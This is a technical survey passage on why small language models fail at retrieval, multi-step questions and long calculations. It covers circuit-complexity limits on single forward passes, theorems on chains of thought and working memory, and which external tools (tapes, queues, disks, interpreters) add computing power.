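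Twelve dimensions are enough for the 46 documents if a computer adjusts the points directly, so dimension was not the obstacle here. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found the same on 20 data sets. They kept the document points that existing models had produced and calculated the best query point for each question. On nearly all the data sets, these ideal points would retrieve at least 95% of the right documents. The networks that turn real questions into points rarely retrieved more than 50%, even after training on similar questions. On one demanding benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter network retrieved 98% of the right documents for its training questions but only 25% for new ones.

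Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task that a small network could do perfectly, and prove that a broad class of training methods cannot learn it in a reasonable time. The theorem does not show that ordinary questions are this hard to learn, but together with the experiments it suggests that better training on questions will help more than larger embeddings. A lookup by exact name, as in Houliston's database, needs no embedding, but the question has to contain the name.

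Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right one but makes reading harder. Gu and colleagues tested a 1.9-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions. Its accuracy was 49% with the answer passage alone, 45% when one irrelevant passage followed it, and 38% when four did. With only an irrelevant passage, accuracy was 19%, compared with 23% with no passage.

### Questions that need several lookups

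Some questions don't contain the words needed to find their answer. Song and colleagues use the example "which team did Joe Buck's father broadcast for?" One article identifies the father as Jack Buck. The team, the St. Louis Cardinals, appears in an article about Jack's brother Bob, which a search for "Joe Buck" is unlikely to return. The system has to read the first result before it can write the next query. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a chain of two steps succeeds 64% of the time and a chain of four succeeds 41% of the time.

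Song and colleagues trained a small network to choose a second passage according to what it adds to the first. The network can select a sentence or two instead of a whole paragraph, so the language model has less text to read. In the Joe Buck example, ordinary retrieval supplied both articles in 235 tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model answered with the father's name. Given 122 tokens from the same two articles, the model named the right team.

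The error breakdown on 7,405 HotpotQA questions separates search from reading. Coverage is not an issue because the pool includes the needed paragraphs. With ordinary retrieval, the search missed a needed source in 14% of questions. In another 25%, the search found the evidence but the 2-billion-parameter model still answered wrongly. The trained network cut missed sources to 8% and wrong answers to 22%, but it left out a needed sentence more often, so exact-match accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. Reading caused more errors than search for this model, though there were only 30 paragraphs to search. On MuSiQue, a harder set of linked questions, the same system answered only 20% correctly.

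### When memory and text disagree

Retrieved text can also contradict what a model has stored. Sometimes the stored answer is out of date and the model should follow the text. For example, a model trained before the 2026 football World Cup final will name Argentina as champions, and a retrieved report of Spain's victory should override that. If the text is wrong or malicious, the model should rely on its memory instead.

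Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorized answer 24% of the time on average. The rate was 58% for countries' official languages and 7% for company founders.

Larger models more often answered from memory when the prompt contradicted it, partly because they had memorized more facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no remembered answer to conflict with one. Seventeen of the 31 models also answered from memory more often about countries that appear often in ordinary text. A small model is therefore most likely to follow the database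 on obscure facts, which it most needs to look up, but it will follow a wrong entry as readily as a correct one.

Other influences are harder to predict. Training raw models to be assistants made the Qwen3 models rely on memory 13 points less on average, but made the Ministral 3 Instruct models rely on it 21 points more. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false statement made every model more likely to repeat it. The wording of the question mattered most. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question-and-answer format with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 points.

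This sensitivity also complicates Pandey's finding that retrieval spoils correct answers. Pandey counted a question as one the model could answer alone if the model got it right under a single prompt without retrieval. Any change to that prompt, even one that added no passage, would probably make some of those answers wrong. Rewording the same questions without adding text would show how much of the 42% to 64% loss comes from the retrieved passages.

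## What a fixed-size network can compute without tools

A small model fails to recall rare facts because its weights have little room for them. A method of calculation takes up hardly any room, so when a small model fails at a calculation, the cause is usually different. The model may have too few layers to finish the work in one forward pass, too short a context window to hold its intermediate results, or too few tokens to write out the steps. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and a context window of 128,000 tokens. Its layers limit how much sequential work it can do before each token, but it can write thousands of tokens and read them back. Separate theorems cover the limits set by depth, working memory and number of steps.

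### One forward pass as a circuit

Theorists study a transformer's depth by translating the transformer into a circuit of logic gates. Each gate reads some bits and outputs one bit, and the circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for every input length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Any gate except NOT can read the whole input at once.

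Majority gates let a circuit count in a fixed number of steps. With constant inputs added, a majority gate can be made to fire if at least k of its other inputs are 1. To count the 1s among eight bits, a circuit uses eight of these gates in parallel, for k from 1 to 8, and the number that fire is the count. The count is odd if gate 1 fires without gate 2, or gate 3 without gate 4, and so on, and checking this takes only a few more layers. A million bits would need a million counting gates but no more layers.

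Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a forward pass can be computed by a circuit whose depth does not depend on the length of the input. The network represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, attention takes weighted averages of these lists over the earlier positions, and the feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. Averaging n numbers is a counting task, which majority gates can do in fixed depth. Since the number of layers is also fixed, a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

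This translation assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits. With a fixed number of bits, it cannot represent an average over a very long input precisely enough to count, so it falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has the same gates as TC0 except majority.

TC0 includes sorting, division and the multiplication of two n-digit numbers, so limited depth alone does not explain why small models fail at long multiplication when they must answer at once. Width may be part of the explanation. A transformer can compute everything in TC0 if the vectors that represent its tokens can grow with the input, but in a small model their length is fixed. Training is another part, since the two-layer network of Bai and colleagues learned four-digit products only with special training.

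### Multiplying permutations in order

The standard example of a task that seems to need more depth is applying a list of permutations (rearrangements) in order. Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE. Move p sends the objects in places 1, 2 and 3 to places 2, 3 and 1, and move q sends those in places 3, 4 and 5 to places 4, 5 and 3. Applying p and then q gives CAEBD, while q and then p gives EABCD, so the result depends on the order of the moves as well as how many times each appears.

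Counting the moves is therefore not enough. It would be enough for a clock hand, because turning it 3 hours and then 5 gives the same result as turning it 5 and then 3.

Combinations of p and q can reach 60 of the 120 possible arrangements. The 60 permutations that produce them form a group called A5. In the word problem of A5, the input is a list of n of these permutations, and the answer is the single permutation that has the same effect as applying the whole list in order. Working through the list and writing down the running result takes n − 1 steps. A circuit can instead combine neighbours in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 permutations. Each combination is a lookup in a table of 60 × 60 entries. The number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of n, whereas a TC0 circuit is limited to a fixed number.

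Barrington proved in the 1980s that a TC0 circuit for this task would have surprising consequences, because lists of permutations can encode logic. Suppose that p and its reversal appear in a list only if a bit x is 1, and that q and its reversal appear only if a bit y is 1. The list "p, q, reverse p, reverse q" then computes x AND y, because it turns ABCDE into AEBDC if both bits are 1 and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

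Such lists can replace the moves inside a longer list of the same form, so an AND can combine the results of earlier ANDs. Each level of nesting makes the list four times as long, so a circuit with log2 n levels becomes a list of about n² permutations. In the clock example the moves always cancel, and in many other groups they cancel after a few levels of nesting, but in A5 the nesting can continue to any depth. A TC0 circuit for A5 would therefore solve everything in NC1, the class of problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates.

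### Which limits have a complete proof

Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still listed the question as open in September 2026. The claim that one forward pass cannot solve the word problem of A5 at every length depends on this conjecture. Lower bounds of this kind are very hard to prove. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that researchers lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three, and Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

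Open questions about circuits can now be settled quickly. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the 1970s conjecture VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and does not decide whether TC0 equals NC1.

AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, and the proof relies on no conjecture. On random strings of n bits, these circuits barely beat chance when n is large. A transformer that stores its numbers at a fixed precision therefore cannot compute parity in one pass at every length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe two-layer networks that can, but these need more precise numbers as the input grows.

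Chen, Peng and Wu proved another limit without relying on a conjecture, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) restates it. Their task is to apply a sequence of functions, each to the result of the one before. A transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in one pass if the product of its number of attention heads, the size of each head and the bits per number is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. For one layer the exponent is 1/16. Even a one-layer toy network with one head of eight 8-bit numbers has a product of 64, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 64^16 tokens, or about 8 × 10^28, which is far longer than any prompt a real model might receive.

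### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues turn these ideas into limits on accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it, where "shallow" means TC0 with the depth and the rate of growth in size fixed in advance. A task is serial if its ceiling stays below 100% as inputs get longer. It is maximally serial if the ceiling is no better than guessing, and the word problem of A5 is in this group if TC0 differs from NC1. (The proof uses a slightly stronger form of the conjecture.)

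A task might be hard only on a few unusual inputs, which would leave its accuracy ceiling close to 100%. If the conjecture holds, A5 is not such a task, because any list can be disguised as a random one. To do this, one picks random permutations h0, h1, …, hn and replaces each item g_i in the list with "reverse h_(i−1), then g_i, then h_i". In the product, each h between the two ends cancels with its own reversal, leaving the reversal of h0, then the true answer, then hn. Anyone who knows h0 and hn can recover the answer, but the disguised list itself is completely random. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, one could disguise any list many times in parallel and work out its answer from the pattern of outputs. A shallow circuit could then solve every list, which the conjecture forbids.

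He et al. prove three theorems about chains of thought. According to the Necessity theorem, replacing a model's chain with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a repeat of the question, lowers the model's accuracy to the task's ceiling or below. The Depth theorem limits how closely a shallow procedure can imitate the model's chains. If a model is 90% accurate on a task with a ceiling of 20%, the probabilities that the model and the procedure assign to some set of chains must differ by at least 70 percentage points. The Locality theorem states that a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does, so all the serial work happens in the chain.

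The proofs share one step. A model without a chain of thought answers in a fixed number of passes, and a fixed number of shallow circuits run in sequence is still a shallow circuit. This limits what the network can compute when it answers, so it holds however the model was trained.

The theorems therefore apply to distillation, so a student that learns to give the teacher's answers without writing any steps cannot exceed the ceiling, however good the teacher is. Filler tokens do not help, because they add width but not depth. Replacing written steps with a fixed number of hidden ones fails for the same reason as answering at once. Distillation loses nothing on tasks with a ceiling of 100%, and He and colleagues expect classification and routing to be such tasks.

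These theorems are about long inputs. They do not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail, because at any single length a large enough circuit can store every answer. Pairing neighbours also uses depth efficiently. If each layer could do one round, a 32-layer model could in principle multiply billions of permutations in a single pass.

### Experiments with erased chains

He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch to multiply lists of 8 to 128 elements of A5. Models that wrote down each running product got every length right. With this chain of products replaced by filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy was 1.5% to 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models trained on lists of 32 elements with three kinds of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71% to 80% with a chain and the same as guessing without one.

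Models that never wrote a chain of thought could follow only the start of a list of permutations, even when training supplied the correct running product at every position. Two-layer networks kept track of about 8 permutations, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Added depth helps, but the longest list a trained network can handle in one pass is far shorter than a billion.

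Some failures in these experiments come from training, not from the ceiling. The group A4 × Z5 also has 60 elements, but its word problem has a ceiling of 100%. Models without a chain got a quarter of the answers right at length 128, because they learned the part that counting can solve and guessed the rest. He and colleagues also trained models to write only every second, fourth or later running product, and all stayed at chance. The theorems do not predict this, because a chain half as long as the list still grows with the list. A four-layer network that can follow 30 permutations in one pass should be able to multiply two at each step, so training probably failed to find the method.

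The evidence from released models is harder to interpret. He and colleagues posed the A5 problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%. But the models did equally badly on A4 × Z5 and on a cyclic (clock-like) group, which both have a ceiling of 100%, so the low scores do not show that the ceiling limited the models on A5. Even with its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% of lists of four and 29% of lists of eight right, and no model scored above 7.5% on longer lists. The same difficulty appears in long calculations, which a later section covers.

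One study tested distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-32B on competition mathematics, removing the content of each chain of thought and forcing the model to answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the four models lost 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, and 69 on the 2025 one. The smallest and largest models lost similar amounts on MATH-500, but the largest had the highest remaining score, 33%.

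He and colleagues also edited the chains in other ways. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. When they kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME, the model solved 33% of the problems, and 38% of those half-chains already contained the answer. These results fit the Locality theorem, since the model seems mainly to copy an answer it has already written.

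Nobody knows the best scores a network of a given size could reach on MATH-500 and AIME without a chain of thought, so the losses show only how much these models rely on their chains. A model that has learned to reason at length may answer badly when its chain is cut short, and another network of the same size might do better if trained to answer immediately.

### Working memory

A chain of thought removes the depth limit, because each new token adds a forward pass. The context window still limits how much the model can remember while it works. Li and Wang proved that transformers with constant bit-size and a window proportional to s(n) can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that Turing machines can solve with memory proportional to s(n), provided s(n) is at least the input length n.

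One direction of the proof is short. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by keeping the latest s(n) tokens on its tape. At each step, it computes the next token, appends it, deletes the oldest one and clears its workspace. The weights have a constant size, so they fit into the machine's fixed rules.

For the other direction, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue, in which each new token pushes out the oldest. A token contains a symbol from the simulated machine's memory and the machine's current state. To choose the next token, the network reads the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest, looks up the rule for that pair, and writes the new symbol and state.

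For example, a fixed-size network can add 1 to a binary number one digit at a time. The number 11, written with its lowest digit first, is 1, 1, 0, 1. The network starts in the state "carry". For each of the first two 1s, it writes 0 and keeps the carry. It then reads 0, writes 1 and drops the carry, and finally copies the last 1. The window now contains 0, 0, 1, 1, which is 12.

One layer with one attention head is enough. The positional encoding, which encodes how far back each token is, puts the strongest mark on the oldest token in the window, and attention selects that token. The feed-forward part contains the table of rules. When the input gets longer, only the position of the mark has to change. The proof uses an idealized form of attention that puts all its weight on one token, whereas real networks spread the weight across tokens.

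A small number of parameters therefore does not, in principle, prevent a network from performing algorithmic tasks. A small network can contain the rules of a universal Turing machine, which runs any program in its input. But it cannot answer questions about a million unrelated birthdays unless they are in its input, because the counting argument limits how many facts it can store, regardless of its context window or number of steps.

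Li and Wang also note that the input need not include the program. The network could simulate Levin's universal search, which tries possible programs in a systematic order and is as fast as the best algorithm up to a constant factor. That factor grows exponentially with the length of the program being sought, so the remark is only of theoretical interest.

### The number of steps

A small window can support a very long calculation, given enough time. Counting from 0 to 2^40 takes 40 binary digits, so a window of a little over 40 tokens is enough. But the network in Li and Wang's proof has to rewrite the whole number each time it adds 1, producing about 4.4 × 10^13 tokens, which would take some 14,000 years at 100 tokens a second. Li and Wang leave open whether a transformer with the same window could avoid rewriting its memory at every step.

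Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how much a chain of a given length adds. These results assume that the window can hold the whole chain and that precision grows with log n, and some use idealized attention.

| Length of the chain for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n tokens | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
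| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that take polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

A chain of thought of log n tokens adds no computational power, because there are few enough possible chains that a wide circuit can check them all in parallel. With about n tokens, a model can solve the word problem of A5 by writing down each running product.

### Text that outgrows the window

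When a user gives a model more text than its window can hold, what the system can compute depends on what the surrounding software does with the extra text. Cui and colleagues raised this objection in May 2026 and worked out the consequences for several designs, keeping the transformer itself unchanged.

Some software, including coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, has the model summarize the text when the window is nearly full, then replaces the text with the summary. All information about the earlier text must then fit in one window, so the system's memory has a fixed size and it can recognize only regular languages. It cannot check whether two strings are identical, or whether a binary addition is correct, for inputs of every length. The memory can still be large, since a 128,000-token window holds up to about 2.2 million bits at 17 bits per token. A 2,000-token summary,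 however, keeps at most 34,000 bits of information about the earlier text.

Other software keeps the whole text in a queue. It gives the model the tokens at the front, adds the model's output to the back and removes the first token. Cui and colleagues prove that this gives the system memory proportional to the length of the input, even if the model receives only two tokens at a time. If the model can also read and write an external memory freely, the system can compute anything a Turing machine can.

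The main practical consequence of the objection is that the queue design is already a hybrid, because most of its memory is in the software. Li and Wang's theorem describes how much a model can do within its window, but a calculation that needs more memory depends on storage outside the model. Models whose own memory does not grow with the text, discussed in the next section, face this limit from the start.

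### Solutions that training misses

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Two recent analyses give precise results on whether training does so for simple reasoning tasks.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task in which the input describes two separate chains of points and names a starting point, and the model must find the last point of the chain containing the start. If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can do this reliably in one step, but a one-layer transformer can do it by writing each point in turn. The researchers trained the one-layer transformer with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

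If a constant share of the training examples started within a few steps of the end, the network learned to follow chains of any length, in time roughly proportional to the square of the chain length. If every example started far from the end, the network was almost unchanged even after a time exponential in the chain length. A network that has not yet learned the task wanders and eventually jumps at least two places toward or away from the end of a chain. Because the two chains are symmetrical, it is then equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries almost no information about its earlier steps.

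The proof covers a simplified network that starts with a slight preference for moving forward, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained to solve systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on difficulties 1 to 10, although it had never practised on problems as hard as the test problems. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

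Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that ordinary gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track an object through a series of permutations by writing down its position after each one. The trained network can handle problems only up to a constant multiple of the training length, because many different permutations move a given object in the same way, which causes the network's attention to spread over irrelevant parts of the input. A network trained on a task where only one move leads from any given position to any other, as with turns of a clock hand, can handle much longer problems than it trained on.

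Huang and colleagues show that self-training can overcome this. The network solves problems twice as long as those it has mastered, trains on its own solutions and repeats, so the length it can handle doubles each round while its size stays the same. Likewise, if a small student fails at long problems because of its training, longer worked examples may help, but no examples will enable it to answer a maximally serial problem without writing the steps.

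## Which external tools add computing power, and which do not

A transformer can look back at everything it has written, so its working memory grows with its output until the window is full. State space models such as Mamba and older recurrent networks such as the LSTM process text one token at a time. They use each token to update an internal state (a list of numbers of fixed length) and then discard the token. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, whereas a transformer does more work per token as the text grows. The drawback is that the state has to contain everything the model will need later.

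Fixed memory makes it easier to prove which tools add computing power, and the proofs apply beyond state space models. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) shows that any model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. This includes a transformer with a fixed window and nothing outside it, whose state is the window's contents. According to *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026), a state space model that writes intermediate tokens as it reads can trade the length of its state for numerical precision, and only the total number of bits affects what it can compute.

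### More answers than states

Malach, Saremi and colleagues proved in *To Infinity and Beyond* (October 2025) that a model with a fixed number of states fails on any task whose set of likely answers keeps growing. A chain of thought of any length does not help, and neither does a single tool call.

The theorem applies to a task if the number of different answers needed to cover a share α of its problems of size n grows without limit as n grows. Adding two random n-digit numbers qualifies because every extra digit creates more possible sums. Sorting a list and fixing a program with n faulty lines also qualify. Yes-or-no questions do not qualify, however hard they are, because they have only two possible answers.

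Suppose the model has |S| possible states. It reads the problem, writes any amount of reasoning, and may send one command and read the reply. Just before the first token of its answer, it is in one of the |S| states. It receives no outside information after that, so the state determines the whole answer, and the model can produce at most |S| different answers across all problems. Once n is large enough that answering a share α of the problems correctly takes more than |S| different answers, the model's accuracy falls below α.

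Choosing tokens at random does not help. In any given state, the model is right at least as often by always giving the most common correct answer among the problems that lead to that state as it would be by randomizing. There are at most |S| such answers, so the same count applies.

A model with 20 bits of state can be in 1,048,576 different states. Two random seven-digit numbers have about 18 million possible sums. Even if the model could produce the million most likely sums, it would be right only about 11% of the time, and about 1% of the time for eight-digit numbers. A calculator would not help much. It could return the correct sum of two 1,000-digit numbers, but the model has to write out the whole sum, and 20 bits can hold only about six digits of it. Software that passed the calculator's reply straight to the user would avoid the problem, because the answer would no longer have to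 fit in the model's state.

Real state space models have much more memory than this. The Mamba model in these experiments has 130 million parameters and 24 layers with 1,536 channels each. With Mamba's usual 16 numbers per channel at 16 bits each, its state holds about 9.4 million bits, enough to store a number with nearly three million digits, so this theorem would not explain a failure to add 20-digit numbers.

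### Repeated tool calls

The limit disappears if the model can keep calling the tool while it writes its answer, because new information can enter the state between output tokens. Malach and colleagues prove this with a simple tool, a tape that initially holds the problem and accepts four commands: read a symbol, write a symbol, move left and move right.

For any computable task, some Turing machine performs it. The training text records this machine's run on short problems, and each step lists the machine's state, the symbol it reads, the symbol it writes and the move it makes. The learner collects these steps in a table that gives the next action for each pair of state and symbol. Because the table has a fixed number of entries, short problems can supply all the entries that matter. The learner then solves problems of any length with an error rate below a chosen level.

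A machine with 10 states and 5 symbols has 50 state-symbol pairs. For 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, the proof uses 50 × ln(50/0.01)/0.01 ≈ 43,000 examples of each length, up to some maximum. It establishes that this maximum exists but not how large it is. The learner works by matching strings, unlike a neural network trained in the usual way. Whoever prepares the training text must already know an algorithm for the task.

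The experiments used ordinary training. The tool gave the model pointers that it could move one token at a time over the problem and its own earlier writing. To add two numbers, the model moved one pointer to the last digit of each, read both digits, wrote their sum and the carry, and moved both pointers left. It then read its result back in the right order. Each step required only two digits and a carry, so the amount of information the model had to keep in its state did not depend on the length of the numbers.

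After training on additions of up to 5 digits, Mamba and an LSTM perfectly added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Transformers trained on the same records did not generalize to such lengths. Results on the other tasks were mixed. The table shows the largest size at which each model's accuracy was above 5%.

| Task | Largest size in training | Mamba | Pythia (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
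| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 20 digits (79%) |
| Multiplying by a one- or two-digit number, tested on two-digit ones | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 14 digits (12%) |
| Evaluating a network of AND and OR operations | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes (98%) | 1,000 nodes (5%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 12 disks (49%) | 8 disks (100%) |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one rod to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, and because the model also rewrote the position after each move, its solution ran to more than 385,000 tokens. A single wrong token makes the whole solution fail. If errors were independent, a 49% success rate would mean fewer than two errors per million tokens. Mamba's result was the best of ten training runs, which varied widely. Repeated calls remove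 the memory limit, but the model still has to be accurate at every step, and some tasks have a great many steps.

Malach and colleagues also trained Mamba to add without a tool, and with a calculator that it could call only once. Both versions added 5-digit numbers perfectly but rarely got longer ones right. When Mamba had to predict the calculator's outputs itself, it did poorly even on short numbers. These results agree with the theorem about single calls, but Mamba's 9.4 million bits of state were far from full, so the errors more likely came from training than from limited memory.

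A more realistic test used programs in which a variable had to pass through a series of functions to reach the one that needed it. Mamba and Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters learned to repair programs of up to 16 functions by imitating records of other systems doing the repairs. Pythia did better on small programs. On programs larger than any in training, Mamba was much more accurate, but only if the recorded systems had alternated between running the code and editing a few files. Mamba failed on large programs when the recorded systems had read every file once and then written all the edits.

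### Tools with limited memory

The tape in these proofs has unlimited length. A tool with limited memory adds no computing power because a model with a slightly larger state can do the tool's work. Zubić and colleagues proved this in July 2026 by constructing the larger model.

If a model has |S| states and its tool has |M|, a new model can replace both by recording their states as a pair. When the original model would have sent a command, the new one looks up the tool's next state and response, then updates both halves of the pair. It gives the same output as the original model with its tool on every input. There are |S| × |M| pairs, so the new model needs about log2|M| extra bits of memory.

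The tool must also have a limited set of commands and replies, and it must take in the problem one symbol at a time through a fixed rule. Otherwise, an arbitrary process could see the whole problem and then set a single bit of tool memory to record whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can determine in general.

The calculation counts only working memory. A database that never changes has a single state, and log2(1) is zero, so a model can absorb it without using more working memory. Its contents become part of the model's fixed rules, which in a neural network are the weights. The counting argument for facts determines how many parameters they need. Such a database can therefore save a model billions of parameters without adding to what it can compute.

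### Tools with unlimited memory

An unlimited tape gives even a tiny model the full power of a Turing machine. Zubić and colleagues simulate each step of the machine with a read, a write and, if needed, a move. Because the tape holds everything else, the model only has to remember the machine's current state, the symbol just read, and whether it is about to read, write, move or print. For a machine with 10 states and 4 symbols, that is at most 160 combinations, which fit in 8 bits.

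A queue can serve the same purpose if it can grow. The queue design described earlier adds only one token for each one it removes, so its memory never outgrows the input. Cui and colleagues cite a result by Schuurmans and others that a system able to add two tokens at each step can compute anything a Turing machine can.

Some kinds of memory add only limited computing power. Viriyasuthee analyses agents that split a task into subtasks, finish each in turn and pass a short result back to the parent task. If the number of subtasks per task is limited, such an agent is equivalent to a machine with a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item stored last. This machine can check that a string is followed by its mirror image, but not that it is followed by an exact copy. Ordinary retrieval, in which a limited query fetches text from a fixed store, adds no computing power. An agent gains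 full computing power if it can look up its own earlier results under an unlimited supply of labels.

Looking up earlier results also saves time. Suppose a calculation has 30 stages and each depends on all the previous ones. An agent without lookups has to recompute earlier results whenever it needs them, which takes at least 2^29 (about 540 million) operations. With lookups, the number of operations grows roughly as the square of the number of stages, so a few thousand are enough.

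### Comparing two strings

Checking whether two n-bit strings are identical, the task introduced earlier, shows the difference between having a tape and having none. Zubić and colleagues give a short proof that a model without a tool needs at least 2^n states for this task.

Without an external tape, a model that reads two strings in turn and decides whether they match needs at least as many internal states as there are possible first strings. If it had fewer, two different first strings, u and v, would leave it in the same state. If the second string were then u, the model would give the same answer in both cases, but the correct answer is yes if the first string was u and no if it was v. With a tape it can read and write, one small model can compare strings of any length by marking off matching bits.

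The 2^n state count makes the gap look larger than it is. For two 1,000-bit strings, the model needs about 10^301 states, but 1,000 bits (125 bytes) of memory can represent that many. By this measure, the Mamba model above has enough memory for a string of about a megabyte.

The bound also applies only to models that are always right and make no random choices. A model that used random numbers and was allowed a tiny chance of error would need far less memory. It could treat each string as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluate both polynomials at the same random point modulo a 64-bit prime, and compare the results. For strings of 8 million bits, this takes about 200 bits of memory and wrongly accepts unequal strings less than once in a trillion trials. The theorem of Malach and colleagues is harder to avoid because it already allows for random choices and errors.

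The tape can be slow to use. Comparing two 1,000-bit strings takes about two million moves with a single pointer, which has to go back and forth for every bit, but only a few thousand with two pointers. The two tools are equally powerful under the theorem because it does not limit the number of tool calls.

### A terabyte disk

Every real disk has a finite number of possible contents, so the absorption theorem applies when the tool is a disk. A one-terabyte disk, for example, stores 8 trillion bits and has 2^(8 trillion) possible contents. In theory, attaching a disk to a model adds no computing power, because a model with a larger state could do the same work.

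That larger state would need about 8 trillion extra bits, which is more than 60 times the size of all the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each, and about 850,000 times the state of the Mamba model above. A state space model also updates its whole state for every token, whereas a model with a disk accesses it only when needed. A terabyte of internal state is therefore impractical for a small model, while a disk is cheap.

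Whether a tool's memory is finite is therefore a poor guide to its practical value. Comparing that memory with the model's own and with what the task requires is more useful. A pocket calculator that holds two ten-digit numbers has fewer than 70 bits of memory, so a small language model that benefits from one must gain something other than memory. The absorption theorem assumes that the model can apply the tool's rules without error, but a trained network may not have learned exact arithmetic, or may make mistakes when it applies the rules many times.

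Zubić and colleagues also measured how much memory the tape saves for a Turing machine with B states. With a tape, the model needs working memory proportional to log B, although the size of its fixed rules grows roughly as B log B. Without a tape, a state space model that carries out any such machine's state changes with one update per symbol needs a state of exactly B − 1 numbers. For 1,024 states, that is 1,023 numbers without a tape, compared with some multiple of 10 bits of working memory with one.

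Keeping intermediate results outside the model also helps on problems that easily fit in its context window. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, tested this on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. In one condition, the model solved the whole expression in a single response. In the other, it worked through the expression one operation at a time. The model chose the operation, software fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and the software put it back into the expression. The software did no arithmetic and never told the model whether it was right.

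At 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for the larger GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it sometimes left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake. Across all expressions, it reduced GLM's mathematical mistakes from 341 to 126, but answers that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90.

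Qiao and colleagues also prove that a fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, partly because its position signals eventually repeat. Thirty operations are far too few for this limit to matter. The loop probably helped because each call had a short input and one small task. It also let the model make many more calls.

### Short programs for long calculations

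A code interpreter can also save a model from writing out a long calculation, which Lin and Xu call token efficiency. A loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write as a program, but at least ten million if the model describes every step. Another of their examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns. Solving it by elimination takes about 330 million multiplications and subtractions, but the model can write a program that solves it with one call to a numerical library.

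How much a program saves depends on where the data are. The 1,000 equations have a million coefficients, which take up at least a million tokens if they are in the prompt, whether or not the model has an interpreter. The program has the advantage when it can read the coefficients from a file or generate them from a formula.

Lin and Xu give a second argument, based on an idealized function that returns a random but fixed string of m bits for each input. A model that can call the function gets the right string at once, while a model that cannot has to guess and is right 1 time in 2^m. Real functions that behave this way, such as the SHA-256 hash used in cryptography, follow public rules that a model could in principle work through in writing. For these, the interpreter saves steps and prevents mistakes, but it does not make new calculations possible.

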